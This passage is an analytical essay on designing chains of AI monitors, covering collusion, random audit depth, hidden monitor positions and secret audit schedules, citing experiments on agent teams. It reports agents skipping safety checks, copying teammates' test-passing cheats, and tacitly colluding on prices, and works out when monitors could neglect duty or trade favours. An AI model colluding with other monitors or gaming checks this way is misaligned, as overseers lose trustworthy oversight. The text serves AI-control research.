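Lowering the reviewer's penalty and leaving the auditor's at 10 would help more. With a penalty of 2 for the reviewer, the auditor loses only 2*a* by reporting, so even an auditor that cared about the reviewer as much as about itself would report. A penalty of 2 is just enough to keep the reviewer diligent in the running example, since 0.5 × 2 equals what it loses by doing its duty. An overseer could apply the same idea by correcting bad reviews without shutting down the model that wrote them, or by not telling the auditor the consequences of a bad result.

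### When every agent leaves the check to others

Agents can also skip a check because each treats it as somebody else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000, but no program could meet both goals. The experiment measured how the single agents and the teams resolved this conflict.

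The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but no more than about 5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. More capable models did not always have larger gaps, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, in a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation.

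In the transcripts, the sepsis teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results. They were also less likely to fix the ones they found. The average gap across all five models was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

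Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether each programmer had a dedicated reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to provide a written safety specification and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the ability to change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team.

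Diffusion of responsibility is the usual name for this failure, and it can arise among self-interested players. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game introduced by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, everyone benefits if at least one player acts, but acting is costly. Suppose a working program is worth 5 to each agent and testing it costs the tester 1. A lone agent will always test it. With *n* agents who choose independently, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to test with probability

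1 − (1/5)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

Going from two agents to eight lowers each agent's chance of testing from 80% to about 21% and raises the chance that nobody tests from 4% to 16%. Naming one agent to test solves the problem even without a penalty, because the others then expect that agent to act and it can't rely on anyone else.

Srinivasan and colleagues instead favour the explanation that models learn in training to stay within their assigned tasks, which would also explain why naming a safety lead helps. But if so, telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole program should also have helped, and it did not reliably help. That result fits the volunteer's dilemma better. The experiment did not measure whether the agents were trying to save effort, so it does not establish that they acted out of self-interest. Nothing suggests that they agreed to leave the program untested.

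When two reviewers check the same code, each can leave the hard parts to the other. A monitoring chain is somewhat protected against this failure because each monitor has a specific job.

### What agents learn from their colleagues

Agents that see each other's work can also pick up bad conduct without agreeing to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test. In most of the experiments, the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether it had been accepted.

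The table combines results from three experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 workers who saw its verdicts, about a third, went on to cheat. In the running example, a dutiful reviewer deters the worker because the worker loses 10 if exposed. A rejection in this experiment carried no further penalty, so the result doesn't show that deterrence fails. The result in the row above is more worrying, because most agents copied a cheat even after reading that the cheater had been punished.

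Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may look like permission, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The recorded cheat also shows them a method that works, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too. Neither explanation requires collusion or involves calculating who will check the work. The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent warned its teammates in the team chat, 20% of them cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

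All of Vaid's agents were workers. An auditor that sees its colleagues' careless audits pass without objection might copy them in the same way, but the experiments did not test this.

Models differed greatly in how often they reported the faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported it in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Developers don't always rank the same way, however. In another experiment Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

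In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested honest examples as well as bad ones. They placed 1,260 agents, running on seven models, in 420 teams of three and gave each agent a different problem with a faulty test. A scripted fourth teammate was randomly assigned to admit to cheating, to say it had left the faulty test failing and reported it, or to say nothing.

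| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The averages changed little because several models either always cheated or never did. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message because it submitted its work as soon as the tests passed. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually tried an honest solution first, so it was still undecided when the message arrived. Agents that cheated after the bad example were imitating their teammate rather than acting jointly with it. Some of them called cheating "the team norm", but no agent expressed agreement with the cheating teammate in the chat, and agents in only 9 of the 140 teams with that teammate posted anything.

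The experiment also recorded whether agents mentioned the teammate's confession in their final reports. The two Claude models did so in 87% to 97% of reports, and the other models in 0% to 20%. The instructions mentioned no reward for reporting and no penalty for silence, so neither can explain the Claude models' behaviour. These models come close to the inspector that is honest by disposition.

Telling the teams that a human auditor would read their chat barely changed how many agents reported the cheating teammate (31% with the warning, 29% without). But it doubled the share of agents who discussed their tasks in the chat, which the instructions prohibited. Many of those posts pointed out the faulty test, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to inform.

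In the running example, a 0.2 chance that the inspector is honest is enough to keep the auditor diligent. The Claude models' reporting rates are far above 0.2, and the other models' rates are at or below it. But these rates are only a rough guide to how a model would behave as an inspector. The teammate's confession was available to read, though GPT-5.6 Sol could not report a message it had not opened, whereas an inspector has to find the misconduct itself.

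### Whether many different monitors would collude

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that overseers can make collusion very difficult even among systems much more capable than people. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates an argument from an earlier technical report, which lists conditions that help or hinder collusion. The table compares these conditions with those in a code-writing chain whose three monitors are copies of one model.

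| Easier to collude | Harder to collude | The chain of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Few |
| Some systems are enough | One defector ruins the plan | One report can expose the flaw |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Similar |
| Free communication | Narrow channels | Depends on the overseer |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that are hard to observe | Repeated |
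| Shared knowledge of the situation | No such shared knowledge | Largely shared |

Drexler recommends using many varied systems that propose answers, criticise each other's proposals and see only the information they need. A model that doesn't remember earlier questions cannot return a favour or punish a betrayal. Drexler concludes that an overseer could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them.

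Adding monitors makes a report more likely only if the monitors don't all make the same choice. If ten monitors each have an independent 0.2 chance of reporting a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the ten are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 20%. On Drexler's account, a short chain of copies is a poor defence against collusion.

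Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, reject the idea of having AIs monitor each other. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) compares it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children might keep the sociopaths divided for a time, and use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who informs on a plot, but this would fail once the sociopaths could seize the chest. They also argue that monitors must be clever enough to understand the systems they watch, yet not so clever that they become dangerous themselves. Adding more AI systems may only make the arrangement's weak point harder to find.

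The argument also depends on the stakes. If AI systems with aims of their own were helping people build an AI that reliably served humanity, success would end their chance of getting what they wanted. They would have more reason to cooperate with each other at that point than in the thousands of routine cases before it. A record of honest monitoring would therefore be weak evidence of how they would act in the case that mattered most.

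Drexler describes systems that answer limited questions and need not have any lasting goal that collusion would serve. Yudkowsky and Soares assume systems that have long-term goals and can plan how to achieve them. Drexler needs to show only that some arrangement would prevent collusion, whereas sceptics have to explain why every arrangement would fail against sufficiently capable systems. But an overseer would have to maintain Drexler's conditions, which becomes harder when monitors keep long memories or work on shared projects, as many coding agents do.

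Keppo and colleagues provide some evidence on which differences weaken collusion among current models. They repeated their pricing experiment, in which the sellers could not communicate, with different combinations of sellers. "Patient" models have long horizons.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
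| Two models with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The results support Drexler on goals and information. They also support him on the number of participants, although prices were highest with three sellers and fell only when a fourth joined. Pairing a patient model with an older kind of pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error cut the excess to between 2% and 8%. But a difference in size had almost no effect, because the larger model led on prices and the smaller one followed. So an overseer who pairs a large monitor with a small one shouldn't count on the difference in ability to prevent collusion.

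These sellers were colluding tacitly, which makes this the clearest case of joint action among the experiments. It is an imperfect guide to monitors, because a seller that stops colluding can profit at once by undercutting the other, while a monitor that does so gains only if the overseer rewards its report or if it already wants to be honest. Monitors that share a goal may have no incentive to stop colluding, and giving them different data would not create one.

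## Random audit depth and monitors who do not know their place

Neglect spreads down the code-writing chain because everybody knows that no monitor comes after the inspector. The overseer can remove that certainty by deciding at random whether to add each monitor after the first. A reviewer always checks the code. After each monitor's report, the overseer adds another monitor with probability *g*, first an auditor, then an inspector, and so on. The audit depth, or number of levels of monitors used, then varies from case to case. Nobody learns the result of a draw in advance, so no monitor can be sure that it is the last. The same idea applies in Levine and Modica's groups, where a random event ends the rounds of mutual auditing.

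With the usual numbers, a neglectful monitor loses 0.5 × 10 = 5 on average if a dutiful monitor comes next, and nothing if no monitor comes. Its expected loss is therefore 5*g*, while doing its duty costs 1. Duty pays once *g* reaches 0.2, or in general when

*g* ≥ *c*/(*dP*).

If the last monitor is known, the chance *q* that it is honest has to reach the same threshold. But random depth can work without any honest monitors, because each monitor does its duty knowing that another may check it, and the other would do its duty for the same reason.

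The remedy also requires few checks. The average number of monitors per case is 1/(1 − *g*), or 1.25 at the threshold, so 100 cases require about 125 checks. A fixed chain of three monitors would require 300 checks and still unravel. If the overseer raises the penalty to 100, *g* can be as low as 0.02.

### Why neglect remains possible

So far, each monitor has assumed that the next one would do its job. If it instead expects the next one to neglect its job, it loses nothing by doing the same, however likely it is that a next monitor exists. Neglect at every level is therefore an equilibrium for every value of *g*, even when *g* is 1 and the chain never ends, so random depth makes honest monitoring possible but does not guarantee it.

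The outcome depends on what the monitors expect each other to do. If a monitor thinks the next one would do its duty with probability *b*, its expected loss from neglect is 5*gb*, so doing its duty is worthwhile when *b* is at least 0.2/*g*.

| Chance *g* of another monitor | Average monitors per case | Least confidence in the next monitor for duty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | Duty never pays |
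| 0.2 | 1.25 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% |

At 0.2, the slightest doubt about the next monitor makes neglect the better choice. An overseer should therefore choose a higher value, and experiments with people suggest that how much higher matters. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, most of them with random endings. By their seventh game, people cooperated in 14% of first rounds when cooperation was not an equilibrium and in 49% when it was. The rate was 56% when cooperation was also the better reply to a partner equally likely to cooperate conditionally or always defect. Even then, people cooperated very little in some versions of the game.

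By the corresponding test in the monitoring chain, a monitor should do better by doing its duty when *g* is at least 0.4, if the next monitor is equally likely to work or be idle. This is only a rough guide, because people in these experiments played repeatedly with the same partner, but a monitor acts once in each case.

If enough monitors were honest, neglect at every level would be impossible. Suppose a share *q* of monitors do their duty regardless of incentives. Even if all the others are idle, a monitor who neglects its duty has an expected loss of 5*gq*, so the others do better to work once *gq* exceeds 0.2. If *g* is 0.5, more than 40% of monitors would have to be honest.

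### When everybody knows the maximum

No overseer can pay for an unlimited number of monitors. Suppose *g* is 0.5, but the budget allows at most ten monitors per case, and everybody knows the limit. If the monitors also know their own levels, the chain unravels from the tenth back to the reviewer, even though only one case in 512 would reach the tenth monitor when the reviewer is always present.

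Pechon-Elkins and Chun originally described their prisoner's dilemma as lasting either 7 or 15 rounds, with 15 as the known maximum. Players who knew this could still have reasoned backward from round 15.

A chain can unravel even when no level is certain to be the last. If the chance that the overseer adds another monitor falls below 0.2 at any level the monitors can identify, the monitor at that level neglects its duty, and so does every monitor before it. For example, if the overseer adds monitors with probability 0.9 at the first four levels but 0.1 at the fifth, the whole chain fails.

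Keeping the budget secret can help prevent collusion, provided that a monitor at any level would still think another monitor above it reasonably likely. This condition cannot hold at every level, since nobody would believe that an overseer might pay for a million monitors. But a limit that far away would not influence a model that reasons only two or three steps ahead.

### Hiding a monitor's position

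If no monitor knows its position, a known maximum does no harm. Suppose a chain always has *N* monitors, everybody knows *N*, and each monitor thinks it is equally likely to be at any level. The chance that another monitor comes after it is 1 − 1/*N*, so duty pays when

1 − 1/*N* ≥ *c*/(*dP*) = 0.2.

Not knowing their place can keep even two monitors doing their duty. Each expects to lose 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 by neglecting it, compared with 1 by doing it. The last monitor does its duty although nobody will check its work, because it doesn't know that it is last. Backward induction therefore cannot start. Both monitors neglecting their duty is still an equilibrium, as it is with random depth.

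The second monitor does not have to check every case. If the first monitor checks 100 cases and the overseer adds the second in 25 of them, the two carry out 125 checks, and 25 of those are followed by another check. A monitor that cannot tell whether it is first or second therefore has a 25/125 = 0.2 chance of being followed by another, which is exactly the threshold. The economists Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée rely on this kind of uncertainty in a model of auditing.

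*Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* (Gallice and Monzón, 2018) proves a related result for players who act in turn and can see what some of their predecessors did. Each player decides whether to put one unit into a common pot, which is then multiplied and divided equally among all the players. Everyone plans to contribute unless they see that someone has not.

With ten players and a multiplier of 2.5, a player who sees no defection and contributes gains 1.5, whatever its place in the sequence. A player who keeps its unit gains 0.25 for each earlier contributor, which is nothing in first place and 2.25 in last. If the players knew their places, the last would keep its unit and cooperation would unravel. But a player who knows only that its immediate predecessor contributed expects, on average, to be sixth. Keeping the unit would then gain it 1.25, less than the 1.5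 from contributing, so it contributes.

These players cooperate to keep their successors cooperating, whereas a monitor in a chain does its duty because its successor may catch it if it doesn't.

Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested the theory with 85 people in groups of five. Those in the last three positions did not know their place and saw the choices of the two people before them. In theory, they should always have cooperated after seeing two people cooperate, but they did so only 38% of the time. They cooperated about as often after seeing defections. Most participants were free riders, and only about 30% fitted the theory.

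This is discouraging, although the incentive to cooperate was weak. If everyone followed the theory, cooperating would earn 2,000 tokens and defecting 1,900, so a little doubt about the others was enough to justify defection. With two monitors whose positions are hidden, doing one's duty remains the better choice under more doubt. Each does better by doing its duty if it thinks a second monitor would be at least 40% likely to do the same.

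### What gives a position away

A monitor can usually infer its level from its input. The reviewer receives code, the auditor receives a review of code, and the inspector receives an audit of a review. An inspector that knows the chain has three monitors therefore knows that it is last. Gallice and Monzón's players face a similar problem, since a player who sees no earlier choices must be first.

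The overseer can avoid this problem by giving the auditor and the inspector the same material, the code and the review, without telling the inspector what the auditor found. Neither can then tell which role it has. The overseer can still check whether the auditor did its job by comparing the two reports. The reviewer knows that it comes first, but it can infer from this only that an auditor will follow.

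Several monitors could also review the same code independently, so that even the reviewer's job looks like all the others. Differences between their reports would then be harder to interpret, because the others may have honestly missed a fault that only one monitor found. Some penalties would therefore fall on monitors that had done their duty. Monitors may also rely on one another to find faults, unless each is held responsible for what it misses.

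Small clues can undo the arrangement. Suppose there are two monitors, and each sees a time stamp that correctly indicates its position with probability 0.7. If a monitor's time stamp suggests that it is last, there is still a 0.3 chance that another comes after it. Its expected loss from neglect is 1.5, so it does its job.

If the time stamp is right 90% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the monitor neglects its duty. A monitor whose time stamp suggests that it is first then neglects its duty too, because the next monitor would work only if its own time stamp were wrong, which makes the expected loss from neglect 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45. With these numbers, the arrangement works only if the time stamp is right at most 80% of the time. A penalty of 100 would raise that limit to 98%.

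### Favours between the same two systems

Uncertainty about the end can deter neglect, but it can also help two systems cover for each other. Suppose two reviewing models audit each other's work on every batch of code, and each finds that the other approved its part without reading it. The overseer gives a reward of 4 for a report and a penalty of 10 to the reported model. The table shows a model's own payoff.

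| Model's own choice | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | −10 |
| Report | 4 | −6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which silence counts as cooperation. If both know that they will share exactly ten batches, both report in the tenth and, by backward induction, in every earlier one. Cooperation unravels in the same way in the game of one-sided favours that Zhu and colleagues analysed.

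Now suppose that after each batch there is a probability *s* that the two models will share another, and that each stays silent until the other reports, after which both always report. Silence is worth 0. Reporting at once is worth 4 now and −6 in each later batch, for an expected total of 4 − 6*s*/(1 − *s*). Silence is therefore an equilibrium when *s* is at least 0.4, the reward divided by the penalty, even if neither model pays the other. Raising the penalty to 100 would make neglect easier to deter but would also lower this threshold to 0.04.

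The threshold depends on what would happen after a betrayal. If the two would go back to reviewing code properly, each would lose only the usual 1 per batch, and *s* would have to be at least 0.8 for silence to last. In either case, it is also an equilibrium for both to report, so an uncertain end makes this kind of collusion possible but not certain.

An overseer should therefore keep audit depth uncertain across levels but keep each pair's dealings short, with a known end. This recommendation is deduced from the standard theory of repeated games, not from experiments. The safest number of shared cases is one, because the payoff from reporting is then 4 higher than the payoff from silence, without any reasoning about later rounds. Ten shared cases would be riskier with a model such as Gemini 3 Pro, which in Affonso's experiment often cooperated through round nine and defected only in round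 ten. Replacing one partner with a copy of the same model may achieve little if the copy can read the record of earlier favours.

Random depth has another drawback when monitors take bribes. In Strulovici's chain of accusers, the penalty for a false accusation had to be twice the reward for accusing, because the next monitor would detect a lie half the time. If there is only a 0.5 chance of a next monitor, a lie is detected a quarter of the time and the penalty must be four times the reward. To outbid the resulting bribes, the overseer would have to offer the first three monitors rewards of 10, 40 and 160, instead of 10, 20 and 40.

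### How people respond to a random ending

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) compared random and known endings in an experiment where 390 students played prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. In half the sessions, someone rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. In the other half, the students knew the number of rounds, which matched the average length of the random games. The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative once the students had some practice.

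| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10 | – | – | – |
| Exactly two rounds | 13 | 7 | – | – |
| Another round with probability 1/2 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |
| Another round with probability 3/4 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |

Games with random endings produced more cooperation than games of the same average length with known endings, and the gap was widest in the round that players knew was the last. The same two people played together throughout each game, so the result applies most directly to favours within pairs. It supports keeping dealings within a pair short, since people who knew they would meet exactly twice cooperated hardly more than people who met once. Dal Bó also cites an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which the cooperation rate was 55% when partners stayed together, with a 0.9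 chance of another round, but 6% when people changed partners every round.

The students also responded to the exact payoffs. Dal Bó used two versions of the game. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a continuation probability of about 0.45 in one and 0.54 in the other. When the actual probability was 0.5, both players cooperated in only 19% of rounds in the first version, where this was an equilibrium, and in 3% in the second, where it was not.

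People needed practice to respond strongly to the chance of another round. Using their pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising this chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increased cooperation from 49% to 62% in people's first game, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth. AI monitors that carry nothing over from one case to the next would not get this practice unless their training provided it.

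### How AI models respond

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran prisoner's dilemma tournaments between language models and programmed strategies such as tit for tat. They told the models the chance that each round would be the last and varied it between tournaments. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, so mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium with a 10% or 25% chance of ending, but not with a 75% chance.

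| Chance that each round is the last | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory predicts. It mentioned the time horizon in almost all of the explanations that Payne and Alloui-Cros sampled from the 75% tournament. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third of five phases, because successful strategies multiplied from one phase to the next.

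GPT-4o mini seems to have largely ignored changes in how long matches were likely to last. After an opponent had exploited it, it cooperated 17% of the time in the 75% tournament, compared with 16% and 19% in the other two. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as becoming more cooperative as expected matches got shorter, but its overall cooperation rate in the 75% tournament was bound to be high because most matches ended after a single round and it never defected first.

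All matches also had a limit of 30 rounds, which was not in the models' prompt. If the models had known about it, cooperation would in theory have unravelled backward from round 30, even though under 5% of matches would get that far with a 10% chance of ending after each round. The limit did not cause this unravelling as long as the models were unaware of it, which is the argument for keeping a maximum audit depth secret.

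In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated Dal Bó's comparison on six models, using only one of the two versions of the game. The table shows overall cooperation rates. Dal Bó's figures for people combine both versions.

| Ending | People | Six models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10% | 16% | 38% |
| Exactly two rounds | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Exactly four rounds | 21% | 24% | 31% |
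| Another round with probability 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% |
| Another round with probability 1/2 | 27% | 38% | 100% |
| Another round with probability 3/4 | 38% | 38% | 99% |

A game that continues with probability 0 is the same as a game of exactly one round, and people treated the two alike. The models cooperated twice as often in the game with continuation probability 0, apparently just because the prompt mentioned continuation. Most of this difference came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in fewer than 10% of rounds under every kind of ending, even when mutual cooperation was an equilibrium. Teo's largest model also responded to the kind of ending but ignored which round it was in.

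Developers have since released much stronger models, which may respond to probabilities more sensibly. But if a monitor reacted like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the words "another monitor may check your work" might improve its conduct even when *g* was close to 0. Similarly, telling two systems that they might work together again could encourage them to trade favours even if a second meeting was very unlikely. The overseer would also gain little from raising *g*. Going from 0.2 to 0.8 would require four times as many checks without making a monitor that ignored the probability any more diligent.

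## Secret schedules for checks

An overseer can fix the number of monitoring levels and keep secret which cases each monitor will check. This differs from random audit depth, where nobody knows how many levels of monitors will check a case. For example, the auditor may audit one batch of reviews in five, without the reviewer knowing which. If the auditor does its job, the reviewer loses 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 on average by neglecting a review, the same as it loses by doing the work. If the auditor checks slightly more often, the reviewer does better to review every batch properly.

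A secret schedule makes each audit more effective, but it doesn't give the auditor a reason to do any. An auditor that skips its audits catches nothing, whichever batches the overseer assigns to it. Secrecy therefore helps when checks are scarce but actually carried out, for instance when the overseer has time to redo only a few of the last monitor's audits. In the examples below, the auditor does every audit assigned to it.

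### The inspection game

The theory of secret schedules began with arms control. Dresher (1962) asked in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* how best to use a limited number of inspections, for example to investigate seismic events that might be nuclear tests. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, presents the problem as a game between a customs officer and a smuggler. The game lasts a known number of nights, and the officer can patrol on only some of them. The smuggler can make at most one trip, knows how many patrols the officer has, and learns of each one as it happens.

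The officer scores 1 if the smuggler is caught, −1 if the smuggler gets through and 0 if the smuggler makes no trip. The smuggler's score is the negative of the officer's. With two nights and one patrol, the officer's score depends on what both players do on the first night.

| Officer's choice on the first night | Smuggler waits | Smuggler goes |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | −1 | 1 |
| Save the patrol | 0 | −1 |

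If the smuggler waits on the first night while the officer patrols, the second night is unguarded and the smuggler gets through. If the officer saves the patrol instead, the smuggler knows that the officer will patrol on the second night and stays at home.

Any predictable plan fails, because the smuggler will choose the other night. If the officer patrols on the first night with probability *p*, the officer's average score is −*p* if the smuggler waits and *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 if the smuggler goes. The two scores are equal when *p* is 1/3, and the officer then averages −1/3 whatever the smuggler does. With any other *p*, the smuggler could choose whichever option gives the officer the lower score. By a similar calculation, the smuggler goes on the first night with probability 1/3.

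Adding a third night makes the officer's position worse. If the first night passes without a patrol or a trip, the two-night game remains, which is worth −1/3 to the officer. The officer's best *p* for the first night now solves

−*p* − (1 − *p*)/3 = 2*p* − 1,

which gives *p* = 1/4 and an average score of −1/2. The patrol falls on the first night with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and on the third with probability 1/2.

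von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a more general version. If there are *n* nights and one patrol, and getting caught costs the smuggler *b* times what a successful trip would bring, the smuggler gains on average

(*n* − 1)/(*n* + *b*).

With three nights, raising *b* from 1 to 10 lowers this gain from 0.5 to about 0.15, but no penalty lowers it to zero, because the smuggler can always wait to see whether the patrol comes early.

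The general version also allows several violations. Von Stengel proves that the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on the number of past undetected violations, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain from it. This helps an overseer, who can't know how many neglected reviews have gone undetected.

### The surprise examination

A well-known paradox seems to show that no check within a known period can come as a surprise. *The Surprise Examination or Unexpected Hanging Paradox* (Chow, 1998) presents a version in which a teacher announces that there will be an exam next week and that the day will be a surprise. The students argue that the exam can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would expect it. With Friday ruled out, they would expect a Thursday exam by Wednesday evening, so they rule out Thursday too. They rule out every other day in the same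 way, and are then surprised when the exam takes place on Wednesday.

A reviewer could apply the students' reasoning to an overseer who promises one surprise audit a week, and so neglect every batch. That would be a mistake, even though backward induction correctly predicts the outcome in a chain with an idle inspector. Chow points out a similar difference between the students' argument and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Constant defection is a strange result, but it is consistent with the rules of the game and has a rigorous proof. The students' argument contradicts itself, because it starts from the promise of an exam and concludes that there will be none.

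Ferreira and Zamora Bonilla (2008), in *The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics*, note that the students could just as well have concluded that the exam would take place without being a surprise. The paper models the story as a game in which the teacher decides each day whether to hold the exam and the students decide whether to expect it. In a two-day week with a compulsory exam, the students will certainly expect it on the second day if it hasn't happened yet. On the first day, the only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random, so a surprise is possible but not guaranteed. If the teacher is free to cancel the exam, a surprise is also possible on the second day.

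Sober's *To give a surprise exam, use game theory* (1998) argues that a teacher planning a surprise exam should give the last day, Friday, a probability above zero. If the teacher never chose Friday, Thursday would become the last possible day, and the students could predict a Thursday exam. The teacher must therefore accept some risk of an unsurprising exam.

Chow also reports Karl Narveson's calculation of the probabilities that make the exam as surprising as possible on average, where less likely events count as more surprising. The table compares these probabilities with the officer's best schedule for one patrol in five nights, when *b* is 1.

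| Day or night | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 16.2% | 16.5% | 17.1% | 18.4% | 31.7% |
| Patrol | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 33.3% |

Both schedules give the last day nearly twice the probability of any other day, even though an exam then is no surprise and a patrol then doesn't catch anyone. The extra probability makes an exam on the earlier days less expected and makes it riskier for the smuggler to count on the last night being unguarded.

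Randomising does not remove every weakness of a fixed quota. Suppose the overseer audits exactly one of three batches, chosen with equal probability, and the reviewer sees the audit happen. Until the audit, the chance that the next batch will be audited is 1/3, then 1/2, then 1. All three are above 0.2, so the reviewer does its job. After the audit, it neglects the remaining batches, on average one in three. If the last batch is chosen, the reviewer knows after two unaudited batches that the audit is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* notes the same flaw in choosing an exam day at random.

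The overseer can avoid both problems by giving up the quota. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a professor who rolls a die at the start of every class and gives a quiz whenever it shows a six. A quiz today doesn't make one tomorrow less likely. The next quiz is most likely to come tomorrow, with a probability of 1/6, compared with 5/36 for the day after.

If the overseer similarly audits each batch with a probability of just over 0.2, the reviewer has reason to do its job on all of them. Three batches then need about 0.6 audits on average, compared with one under the quota, which still left a third of the batches neglected. But the workload varies, and about half of all sets of three batches would have no audit.

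### Auditing records after the fact

The smuggler's advantage comes largely from seeing the patrol go by. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspections the other side can observe, such as site visits, from those it can't, such as some kinds of remote surveillance. If the smuggler couldn't see patrols, the officer could choose one of the three nights with equal probability. A trip would then succeed two times in three, and the smuggler's average gain would be (2 − *b*)/3. If that is negative, the smuggler would stay at home and gain nothing.

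| Penalty *b*, relative to the gain from a successful trip | Smuggler's gain if patrols are visible | Smuggler's gain if patrols are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0 |

Keeping the checks secret makes complete deterrence possible with a moderate penalty. A visit to a missile factory is hard to hide, but an overseer can easily hide an audit of code reviews. It can store the code and the reviews, wait until the reviewer has finished the week's work, and only then draw the batches for the auditor. The reviewer then has no audit to watch for while it works, and the last batch of the week is as likely to be audited as the first, even if the number of audits is fixed.

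One drawback is delay, since faulty code may reach customers before the audit. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the aim of nuclear inspections as deterring violations "by the risk of early detection", and early detection matters for software too. The overseer can shorten the delay by making a draw at the end of each day and holding back that day's code until the audits are complete.

### Committing to the schedule

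Von Stengel credits Michael Maschler with showing in 1966 that an inspector may do better by announcing the odds of an inspection and letting a roulette wheel decide whether to inspect. The advantage appears when the inspector prefers compliance to catching a violation. For example, an inspector enforcing an arms treaty would rather catch a violation than miss it, but would rather still that the country obeyed the treaty.

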